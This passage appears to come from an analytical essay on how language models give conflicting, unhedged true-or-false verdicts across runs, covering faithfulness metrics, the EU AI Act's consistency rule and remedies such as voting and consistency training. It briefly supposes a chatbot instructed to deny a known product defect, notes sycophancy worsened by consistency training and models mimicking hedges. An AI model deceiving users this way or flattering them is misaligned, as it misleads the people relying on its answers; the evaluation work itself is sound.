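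A simple average of these scores depends heavily on which claims are chosen. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without hedging. On 90 of them it gives the same answer every time, and on the other ten it splits evenly between two answers. Its average faithfulness is 0.95, even though its wording never indicates which ten answers are unsettled.

To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins to get conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A flat answer's faithfulness equals its confidence. If a model always answers flatly, its bins therefore average about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and its cMFG is 0.5. An auditor needs enough unsettled claims to fill the lower bins, and these may be hard to find if the model is strong and the claims are easy.

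Yona and colleagues treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but one that attaches the same hedge to every answer scores higher, even though its wording is also unrelated to its confidence. If readers take that hedge to mean a confidence of 0.5, the gap between the wording and the model's actual confidence averages 0.25 across the confidence levels, so the cMFG is 0.75. A milder hedge that readers take as 0.8 scores 0.66. A cMFG below 0.75 is therefore not enough to show that a model's hedges carry any information. The auditor should also compare the decisiveness of answers the model nearly always repeats with that of answers it often contradicts.

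In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five Google and OpenAI models, all now obsolete, on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Telling the models to express uncertainty raised the highest score to 0.70, but they often hedged on answers they would have repeated if asked again and didn't hedge on answers they would have changed.

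Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models in May 2026. This range is only a rough guide to current systems, because they name no models for it and it closely matches the 2024 results. A model that hedged every answer equally mildly would also score within it.

### Intention and belief

We usually call people dishonest when they say something they believe to be false or try to mislead someone. A model that answers "true" in six runs and "false" in four may have done neither, although Yona and colleagues describe faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty in their 2026 paper.

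The MASK benchmark uses this narrower meaning. It records "no belief" when a model's answers to neutral questions conflict, so most split verdicts can't count as lies, even when the model states them without hedging.

People can also be dishonest about how much they know. A passer-by who has no idea where the station is might confidently tell a tourist "second left". The passer-by hasn't said anything they believe to be false, but they have misled the tourist about how reliable the directions are, and we blame them because they knew they were guessing. The comparable question for a model is whether, in the run that produced an unqualified answer, it had any information that its verdicts vary between runs.

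Yona and colleagues argue that a model can, in principle, detect its own uncertainty even when it can't detect its errors. Detecting an error about the Danube requires facts about the river, whereas detecting uncertainty requires only information about the model itself, which its weights contain. This argument shows that faithful wording is a reasonable aim for developers, but not that current models can access that information while they write. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to imitate appropriate hedging without detecting its uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

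An auditor can measure and report a gap between wording and confidence, whatever the model believes or intends, but calling the model dishonest requires more evidence. It would be some evidence of dishonesty if the model expressed doubt in its visible reasoning about whether Bucharest was on the river, then left that doubt out of its final answer. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that determined its behavior, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

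### Repetition as a measure of confidence

The formula compares decisiveness, which is the probability a reader gives to the claim being true, with confidence, which is how often the model avoids contradicting itself. Yona and colleagues connect the two by treating hedges as predictions of the model's behavior. On their account, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one.

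A forecast of the model's next answer is useful to a user, but few users would interpret a statement of confidence that way. Someone who reads "I'm confident that the Danube flows through four capitals" will take it as a statement about the Danube. When a model reliably repeats a mistake, its stated confidence can correctly predict its next answer while misleading the user about the facts.

Measured confidence can also differ from a model's credence when the model hedges consistently. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and replies "probably true" on every run. None of its 20 further answers contradicts the first, so its measured confidence is 1. If readers take "probably" as 0.7, the gap between stated and measured confidence is 0.3, and the model would score better if it dropped an appropriate hedge and said "This is true". The problem may be worse for strong models if, as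 Smolin and Wilder's results suggest, a credence only slightly above one half can produce the same verdict nearly every time. Lowering the temperature can also raise measured confidence without giving the model better grounds for its verdict.

Repetition is still a good measure for the reliability test, which is about how often the model contradicts itself. The honesty test needs a second measure as well. Yona and colleagues (2024) say that other estimates of confidence, such as ones based on a network's internal representations, could replace repetition in their formula. An outside auditor can ask the model for a probability in a separate set of runs, then calculate the gap once with repetition and once with the stated probability. If a flat verdict repeats on every run but the model usually gives the claim a 65% chance of being true, the wording is probably too strong, even though the original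 formula would give it the top score.

### What a faithful model can still get wrong

A model whose wording matches its confidence perfectly can still be confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes and think only better knowledge can remove them. For example, GPT-5 mini's unanimous wrong verdicts on business hypotheses would all get a faithfulness score of 1 if the model stated them without hedging.

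Some of these errors should not be called honest. A company could instruct its chatbot to deny a known defect in a product. The chatbot would deny it on every run, without hedging, so the formula would give no gap between confidence and consistency. To detect this, the auditor has to ask the same question without the instruction, as the MASK benchmark does, and compare the answers. A model that says "true" to nearly everything would also look faithful, although its verdicts barely depend on the claims. So a high faithfulness score for a stable error shows only that the confidence of the model's wording matched how consistently it gave the same answer.

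A model can be faithful but useless. If its verdict rate were 0.5 on every claim and it always replied that it might say either "true" or "false", its wording would accurately describe its state, but nobody would have reason to consult it. Yona and colleagues make a related point about calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

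Hedges in current open models are only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions at temperature 0, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer would have less certain wording than a randomly chosen right one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

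The models often presented guesses as answers to the incomplete questions. They asked for clarification or declined on about a third of these questions. When they answered, they had to guess which chief the question meant, but only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Sadi and colleagues planned to repeat the questions but did not, so we can't tell how many of the unhedged errors were stable and how many would have changed on another run.

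### Why a flat split is a failure without deceit

Even if a model has no intentions and can't deceive anyone, it fails users when it gives some an unqualified "true" and others an unqualified "false" for the same claim. Each user sees only one run and can't tell from the reply "This is true" whether the model would give that answer every time or six times in ten. The user therefore can't decide how much to rely on the answer, and whether they are misled depends on a random draw they don't know took place.

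Asking the model again is a weak check on its verdict. If the model gives one verdict in 60% of runs and the opposite in the other 40%, two runs agree 52% of the time, so about half of the users who try a second conversation will see a matching answer and may take it as confirmation. With a 90/10 split, 82% will see a matching answer.

Split verdicts also make errors harder to find and correct. If a model is wrong on every run, a developer who checks a complaint will see the error immediately. If it is wrong on one run in ten, a developer who repeats the question five times will more often than not see nothing wrong. A journalist or regulator who tests the product once does not learn what it told other people.

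The consequences are more serious if the verdict decides something. GPT-4o ruled both ways on many of the appeals court questions. If a court resolved disputes with a model like that, a losing party could fairly complain that another run might have ruled in their favor. The complaint would be just as valid if the model's reasoning was sound on every run.

### The case for tolerating variation

An argument from the ethics of automated hiring supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose ten companies use the same screening program, and it rejects a qualified applicant for some accidental reason. She loses all ten jobs. If the companies used ten different but equally accurate programs, those programs would probably make mistakes about different people, and she would still have a chance at most of the jobs. On this view, the serious harm is being shut out everywhere, and an isolated arbitrary decision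 does not in itself wrong the applicant. One remedy is to choose at random among equally good programs for each decision.

A stable error in a popular chatbot can mislead more people than an inconsistent one. If a thousand people ask about a true claim, a model that always says "false" misleads all of them, while one that says "true" 60% of the time misleads about 400. Some of those 400 may also compare answers with the other 600 and discover the disagreement. If the model always gives the same wrong verdict, users who compare its answers won't find any disagreement.

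The case for randomness is weaker for facts than for jobs. Jobs are scarce, so spreading a screening program's mistakes among applicants also spreads opportunities. But giving one user a correct verdict takes nothing away from another. Randomness is an improvement only over being wrong every time, and being right would be much better.

Sometimes the choice is between scattered errors and shared ones. Suppose a model splits 60–40 on each of 100 claims, and the more common verdict is right on 70 of them. Ordinary sampling gives the wrong verdict 46% of the time. Always giving the more common verdict reduces this to 30%, but all the errors then fall on the same 30 claims, and every user who asks about those claims is misled. For trivia, the lower error rate is clearly better. For a claim about a drug interaction, a mistake that reaches everyone may be bad enough to make scattered errors preferable,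 though looking the claim up would be better than either.

The hiring argument also allows exceptions where someone has made a promise or invited others to rely on a procedure. An employer who announces the criteria for a job may owe it to applicants to apply them. A company that sells a fact-checking product seems to make a similar commitment, because it invites users to believe that each verdict depends on the claim. It can't easily defend flat verdicts that vary on the grounds that nobody has a general right to consistent decisions.

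Variation is easier to defend on contested questions. There may be no settled answer to whether moderate drinking protects the heart, and competent people disagree about whether a particular restriction on speech is "necessary". If a model picked one side and repeated it to millions of users, it would be reliable, but it would misrepresent the debate and might influence it. Opposite verdicts at least don't push everyone the same way, but each user still sees only one, so a better answer would describe the disagreement and explain what it depends on.

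An auditor can decide before the runs which claims have a single correct verdict. If the model's verdicts on one of those claims differ between runs, that is a reliability failure, and if the replies state the conflicting verdicts without hedging, they also fail the honesty test. On contested claims, the auditor should report the variation separately and check whether the replies mention the dispute. Some variation is harmless even on settled claims, such as when only the explanation changes or when the fact itself has changed between runs.

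### What developers' rules ask

Two leading developers ask for something like the honesty test in their published documents on how their models should behave. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This is close to faithful uncertainty, because it compares the model's wording with the model's own state and rules out both needless hedging and false assurance. It also assumes that the model has some level of confidence to convey.

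The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with trying to avoid factual and reasoning mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). The reason given is that a user who knows an answer is uncertain can make a better decision. On this reasoning, a hedge is most valuable when the answer is wrong, whether or not the model would have repeated it. A model that repeats a false claim without hedging on every run could satisfy Anthropic's rule, if it really is confident, without serving the purpose of OpenAI's.

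Both rules concern the wording of an individual reply. A model could follow them and still give two users opposite verdicts, as long as it hedged both. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, whose defaults cover honesty and factuality. A test that grades one reply to each question can't detect a flat split, where the model gives opposite verdicts without hedging, because "This is true" looks the same whether the model's verdict rate is 1 or 0.6. The evaluator would have to repeat the question and compare the wording of the replies with the verdict rate.

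### Whether Article 15 covers variation between runs

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a legal duty of reliability. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The law probably uses "consistently" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, though someone who gets a different verdict on a second run might reasonably say that the system doesn't perform consistently.

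The law directly requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). These include certain products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as employment, education and the administration of justice. A system that helped a court establish facts could count as high-risk, but a general chatbot asked about the Danube normally would not. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The EU postponed them to these dates in an amending law published on July 24, 2026, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

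The Act doesn't define "consistently". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest it could mean low variance in a performance metric over time, and regard some random variation as unavoidable. Gardhouse and colleagues find no definition in the prevailing technical standards either. They say that in practice people usually assess consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. The phrase "in those respects" supports this reading, because it ties consistency to the system's level of accuracy rather than to its individual outputs.

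A system can meet that standard while often contradicting itself. Suppose it judges 1,000 claims, and is always right on 700, always wrong on 100 and right half the time on the other 200. It will get about 800 right on each pass through the list, and on 95% of passes its accuracy will be within about 1.4 percentage points of 80%. A regulator who tracked accuracy from month to month would see a very steady system, but any two passes would give opposite verdicts on about 100 claims.

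Other parts of the law better support a duty that covers individual verdicts. Article 15 also says that high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur within them. Variation between identical runs fits the ordinary meaning of an inconsistency within a system, although Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems. The European Commission's *Recital 74* says that regulators should judge consistent performance in light of a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A high flip rate would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of giving a court one verdict on each factual claim. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which translates the Act into technical tests for language models, includes consistency benchmarks under Article 15.

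Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, make the most developed argument for looking at individual cases. They study models that have nearly the same overall accuracy but make different predictions about particular people. If half of the equally good models would accept a job application and half would reject it, the applicant's result depends on which model the developer happened to choose. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness conflicts with the Act, because its documentation rules refer to accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall accuracy. They propose to measure it with a conflict ratio:

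conflict ratio = (number of models that give the less common prediction) / (number of models)

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. They also suggest reporting the share of people whose ratio exceeds some threshold.

The same formula works for runs. With six "true" verdicts and four "false" ones, the Danube claim has a conflict ratio of 0.4. The legal argument is harder to apply to runs. Frohnapfel and colleagues discuss disagreement between separately trained models, which an applicant never encounters because the developer uses only one of them. Variation between runs happens in the system people use, so it seems at least as arbitrary. But the documentation rules refer to people, not claims, and would apply most naturally when a verdict is about someone, such as whether an applicant holds the degree they list.

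In one of their simulations, half of the cases were impossible to predict, so equally good models should have split evenly on them. Models trained on the same data agreed far too often on those cases. Training just 200 models on different random samples of the data came much closer to an even split. An auditor who repeats a single wording can similarly underestimate disagreement, because every run shares the effect of that wording.

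Until regulators or standards bodies define the term, a provider has to decide what to measure. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a checklist for recruitment systems. Its questions cover how providers check that accuracy and robustness last throughout the lifecycle, and what limits those checks have, such as how often they take place. A provider could answer with monthly accuracy figures, which would probably satisfy the narrow reading. Adding the flip rate on repeated, identical cases would take little extra work and would show how much an individual result depends on the run.

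## Reducing the variance

Most remedies for inconsistent verdicts make a model give the same verdict on a claim more often. Whether this also makes the model correct more often depends on which verdict it already tends to give on each claim. The table lists six remedies, starting with the one that changes the system least.

| Remedy | Variation it reduces | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
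| Fixed decoding | Random draws between runs | Almost none, if the provider allows it | Effects of wording, stable errors |
| Majority vote over runs | Most variation between runs | One full query per vote | Effects of wording, stable errors |
| Vote over several wordings | Variation between runs and between wordings | Extra queries, and paraphrases that a person must check | Errors common to all wordings |
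| Evidence from search | Variation caused by missing knowledge | Search fees and delay | Differences in the pages retrieved, errors in those pages |
| Several models | Dependence on one model | Fees for every model | Errors that the models share |
| Training for consistency | Whatever variation the training penalises | A training run and access to the weights | Errors in the model's original majority verdicts |

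### Fixed decoding

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, and kernels whose results don't depend on batch size remove the remaining rounding differences. Commercial services rarely promise such kernels, and without them the leftover noise varies widely between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared four models as judges at temperature 0 on one cloud platform. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual verdict 0.13% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 5% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and many of these newer models accept no temperature setting.

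Fixed decoding can also turn noise between runs into disagreement between wordings. Suppose a model returns "true" with probability 0.6 for one wording of a claim and 0.4 for another. At temperature 1, two runs with the same wording disagree 48% of the time. At temperature 0.2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the disagreement falls to 21%. At temperature 0, the model always returns "true" for the first wording and "false" for the second, so runs with the same wording never disagree. But two users who each pick one of the wordings at random get opposite verdicts half the time at every temperature.

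Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found this effect in models that compare two answers and choose the better one. They had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers, in both orders and with 48 wordings of the instructions. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. It also rose by 1.4 points in Gemma 4 31B, and the increases appeared again with new answer pairs and new wordings.

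Overall disagreement still fell. Agreement between calls with different wordings rose from 57% at temperature 1 to 71% at temperature 0. But an auditor who repeated only one wording would have seen almost none of the remaining disagreement. An auditor who compared wordings without subtracting chance variation would also have missed the change, because the uncorrected estimate was 5.5 points at both temperatures.

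### The arithmetic of a majority vote

A system can also leave the temperature alone, run the question several times and return the most common verdict. Let r be the chance that a single run is right. With nine independent runs, the vote is right when at least five runs are right, which has the probability

P(vote is right) = Σ C(9, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine runs are right. If r is 0.6, exactly five runs are right 25.1% of the time, six 25.1%, seven 16.1%, eight 6.0% and all nine 1.0%. The total is 73%. If r is 0.4, the same formula gives 27%.

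| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a vote of nine is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

Voting therefore exaggerates whatever lean the model already has. The error equation from the audit design shows what happens to bias and noise (figures rounded):

| | Error rate | Bias² | Noise² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, right 60% of the time | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
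| Vote of nine such runs | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| One run, right 40% of the time | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Vote of nine such runs | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The vote removes the same amount of noise in both cases, but it reduces the bias in one and increases it in the other. Averaging numerical judgments doesn't change their bias. But the average of many true-or-false verdicts is a number such as 0.4, which has to be rounded to give a verdict, and rounding it to "false" changes the bias.

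When a system must answer "true" or "false", reducing its noise always changes its bias too, because both depend on r, the probability that it answers correctly. The noise is zero only when r is 0 or 1. If r starts at 0.4, always giving the majority verdict removes all the noise but raises the error rate from 60% to 100%.

The benefit of voting across a set of claims depends on how many the model usually gets right and how many it usually gets wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time on each of 100 claims and 40% of the time on each of another 100, voting raises its accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second by the same amount, so its overall accuracy stays at 50%.

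### Why runs of one model share its errors

The usual case for voting assumes that voters make mistakes about different claims, but runs of one model don't, because they all use the same weights. The random draws are independent, but every run has the same chance of an error on a given claim.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 70 claims and 20% of the time on 30 others. Its average accuracy is 69%. Nine voters who were each right 69% of the time and erred independently would reach 89% by majority vote. A majority vote over nine runs of this model reaches only 71%. With more runs, the figure approaches 70%, because the vote gets all of the 70 claims right and all of the other 30 wrong.

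*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. It also gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would be equally steady:

effective voters = n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

where n is the number of votes and γ is the correlation between them. In the example γ is 0.48, so nine runs are worth about 1.9 independent voters and a thousand are worth about 2.1. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

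Errors of this kind can be very stable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the matching answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but right slightly more often, 52% of the time against GPT-4.1's 48%. These models date from 2025 and the questions were very hard for them, so the error rates don't carry over to current systems.

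High agreement is even weaker evidence for a true-or-false verdict than for Ding's questions. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that a model can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if most of its errors are the same wrong answer. If its errors always spread evenly over four wrong answers, none of them can get more than a quarter of the votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right. But a true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so all errors are the same and no level of agreement can guarantee that the majority is right.

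### Votes of three runs and of fifty

Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking study also tested how much voting helps. Three open models judged three times whether each summary was factually consistent with its source article. The summaries came from a benchmark that combines six earlier datasets. In one example, the article describes a white humpback whale swimming off eastern Australia, but the summary reports the capture of a humpback off the Western Isles.

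Haldar and Hockenmaier then compared three ways to get a verdict: a single run with ordinary sampling, a majority vote of the three runs, and a run with sampling turned off. They scored each against human labels using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so a model that gave every summary the same verdict would score 50%.

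| Model | Krippendorff's alpha over three runs | Single run, average | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote beat the average single run for all three models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, it also beat the best of the three runs. It helped the most consistent model least because that model had the least noise to remove.

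Turning off sampling gave scores 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than a single sampled run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, but none of the drops was larger than the typical difference between sampled runs. It is safer to conclude that turning off sampling made the models repeatable without making them more accurate. A vote can do better because it picks the most common final verdict, while greedy decoding picks the most likely next word at each step and may reach a less common verdict.

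Even after the vote, Qwen3's balanced error rate was 19.4%. Chance disagreement between two labels can't exceed 50%, so the model's alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagreed on at most about 11% of summaries. Noise is half the disagreement rate, so it accounts for at most about 5 points of the model's overall error rate. The rest was probably bias, which more runs would not have fixed.

The models were less consistent when they had to choose the better of two conversations. Their alphas fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, and Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The alphas barely changed when Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of a model's reliability without making any single run more reliable.

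A majority vote over more verdicts gives a steadier result, with diminishing returns. Yagubyan tested how few verdicts would have been enough by repeatedly drawing a small random sample from the 50 verdicts on each pair of replies and checking whether the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Runs in the vote | Matches the 50-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 3 | about 90% |
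| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

Yagubyan found little further gain on average beyond about 20 runs, but the number of runs needed varied widely between questions. On the 14 questions where the models' verdicts rarely changed, three runs were enough for a 95% match. On the other 15, it took 15 runs to reach a 90% match and more than 50 to reach 95%.

To have a 95% chance of finding a model's usual verdict by majority vote, an auditor needs three runs if that verdict appears 90% of the time, about 65 if it appears 60% of the time and about 270 if it appears 55% of the time. The majority also means least on the claims that need the most runs, because the model is almost evenly split on them. Yagubyan sensibly suggests starting with five to ten runs and adding more only where the verdicts are close.

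Yagubyan counts an outcome as incorrect when it differs from the 50-run majority, but nobody checked whether that majority was right. The curve shows how quickly a vote settles, and a model that gave the same false verdict every time would settle after one run. The small votes also came from the same 50 verdicts that determined the majority, so they agree with it somewhat more often than votes from fresh runs would.

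### Voting over several wordings

A vote can use a different wording for each run with almost no extra queries. Suppose a model always gives the right verdict under 60% of reasonable wordings and the wrong one under the other 40%. If all nine runs in a vote use the same randomly chosen wording, they all give the same verdict, so the vote is right 60% of the time. If each run uses its own randomly chosen wording, the vote is right 73% of the time, by the same calculation as before.

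Wording has a considerable effect. Yagubyan also tried a second, equivalent set of instructions on ten of the questions with two models, and the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed little between paraphrases, but the models switched between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, with mismatch rates above 23% in the worst cases.

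Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly, and they suggest that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. That may be so for open questions. For true-or-false claims, one correct answer would prove very little, because a model that guessed at random would be right on at least one of five wordings 97% of the time. A vote across wordings gives the right verdict only if most of the wordings do.

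The choice of question wording also affects how often a vote ties. A model that tends to answer "yes" leans towards "true" when asked "Is this claim true?" and towards "false" when asked "Is this claim false?" Using both forms equally cancels this tendency, but if the model answers "yes" every time, the vote ties.

Feng and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in models that favor whichever answer comes first. They called the model four times, using two wordings with the answers in both orders, then took a vote and abstained if it was tied. In a simplified case, the model picks the right answer 60% of the time on average. If the order has no effect, the four-call vote is right 47.5% of the time, wrong 17.9% and tied 34.6%. The average is also 60% if the model always picks the right answer when it comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second. The vote is then right 36% of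 the time, never wrong, and tied 64%.

Lowering Qwen's temperature had a similar effect. Even splits between the two answers rose from 19% of votes to 39%, and in almost all the splits at temperature 0, every call had chosen the answer it was shown first. With abstention on ties, accuracy fell by an estimated 1.9 points, though the uncertainty range included a sizeable gain. When Feng and colleagues broke the same ties with a coin toss, they estimated a gain of 8 points. Changing the tie rule moved the estimate by 9.8 points, half the increase in ties, because a coin toss gets half of them right.

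Wrong decisions fell by 12.8 points under the original rule, so a system that abstains on ties may still be better if a wrong verdict does much more harm than no verdict. Neither rule can help when the model clearly leans the wrong way. Feng and colleagues split a vote's squared error into two parts: how much votes scatter around the model's average, and how far that average is from the right answer. Lower temperatures reduced the scatter in Qwen and Gemma. They also moved Qwen's average closer to the right answers, but Gemma's total error hardly changed.

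An auditor can't assume that more calls are better. Feng and colleagues used earlier measurements to choose between a single call and a four-call vote under five combinations of model, temperature and tie rule. On 120 new items, the chosen method was on average 5.9 points more accurate than the alternative.

### Evidence from search

Repeating or rewording a question gives the model no new information, but search can, and that can change the chance that a run is right. If a good source raises that chance from 40% to 90%, the chance that a majority vote of nine runs is right rises from 27% to 99.9%.

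Evidence from mathematics suggests that outside checks correct errors that further reasoning does not. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems from three open reasoning models. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16, so no method of choosing among them could have found it. Asking the same model to reason further rarely changed the result. Writing and running a program corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement they tested. A fact-checker can likewise run a program to check claims that involve a calculation, and look up a reliable document for most others.

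But search adds variation of its own, because different wordings retrieve different pages. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, given five Wikipedia passages per question. On a set of trivia questions, the passages retrieved for two paraphrases overlapped by 33% (shared passages divided by all the distinct passages in both lists). A second model judged how far the answers to different paraphrases conveyed the same information, and the score was 78%. Giving every paraphrase the same passages raised the score to 89%, and from 48% to 70% on harder questions that required several facts. Decoding was deterministic, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

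A fact-checking product could save the pages it finds for a claim and reuse them for later users. This would remove the variation that comes from searching afresh, but every later verdict would depend on the first search. Suppose half of all searches find a good page, with which the model is right 90% of the time, and half find a misleading page, with which it is right 20% of the time. If nine runs each search afresh, their majority vote is right 62% of the time. If all nine use the same saved page, the vote is almost always right when the page is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so on average it is right 51% of the time. A company that saves pages should therefore have someone check them, or at least collect several sources first. It also has to update them when the facts change.

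### Several models

Asking different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same claims, the vote is still right 80% of the time but costs three times as much as asking one model.

Models from different companies share errors. In a small follow-up, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this can affect voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. On a true-or-false claim, that figure would always be 100% because there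 is only one wrong answer.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This may not reflect what the models know, because if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. As with paraphrases, a right answer somewhere in the group is of little use unless something outside the vote identifies it.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors among models that judge other models' answers, and found that panels mixing leading commercial models with open ones gave the most independent information and the highest accuracy. It also warns against counting every vote as separate evidence. In up to 28% of comparisons, doing so made one system look significantly better than another when a test that allowed for related votes found no significant difference.

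*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares panels of different models with repeated runs of one model. When the members are equally accurate, a mixed panel can be more accurate because its members are less likely to make the same mistakes. But agreement among one model's runs can be a better guide to which of its answers are right. A company might therefore choose a mixed panel to get the best verdict, but repeated runs of one model to flag answers that may be wrong.

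For most fact-checking products, it makes sense to compare a panel with its best member, because adding weak models can worsen the results. A panel's verdicts also depend on which models it includes, so a competitor using a different set may still reach opposite verdicts.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also change the model itself. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalises a contradiction between two answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score groups of related answers. In the simplest version, training maximises

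(ordinary training score) + λ × (consistency score)

where the consistency score is 0 if two answers agree and −1 if they conflict, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The two questions might be paraphrases, or the same question from users with different opinions. They might also be a claim and its negation, in which case the right relation is that the answers differ.

The consistency score is easy to compute because it needs no answer key, but a model can score well without giving useful verdicts. For example, a model that always answered "true" would never contradict itself on paraphrases. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

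Several groups have tested what happens when a model's own majority answer is the only guide. The system samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the model for giving it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that each full round of such training would change the probability p of the majority answer to

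p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the round. If β is 1 and the majority answer starts at 0.60, it rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three rounds. If the majority is wrong and there is only one other answer, the right one falls from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Like a lower temperature, it strengthens the model's existing lean, but it does so permanently.

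Their experiments used mathematics problems and a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. At first, training on the majority answer worked at least as well as training on the correct answers. Later the model agreed with its own majority answer more and more often while its accuracy fell. The most stable settings they found delayed the decline until about 1,000 training steps. In a separate test, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time and rewarded it for being certain. In 22 of 25 cases it became more certain of the answer it already favored, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

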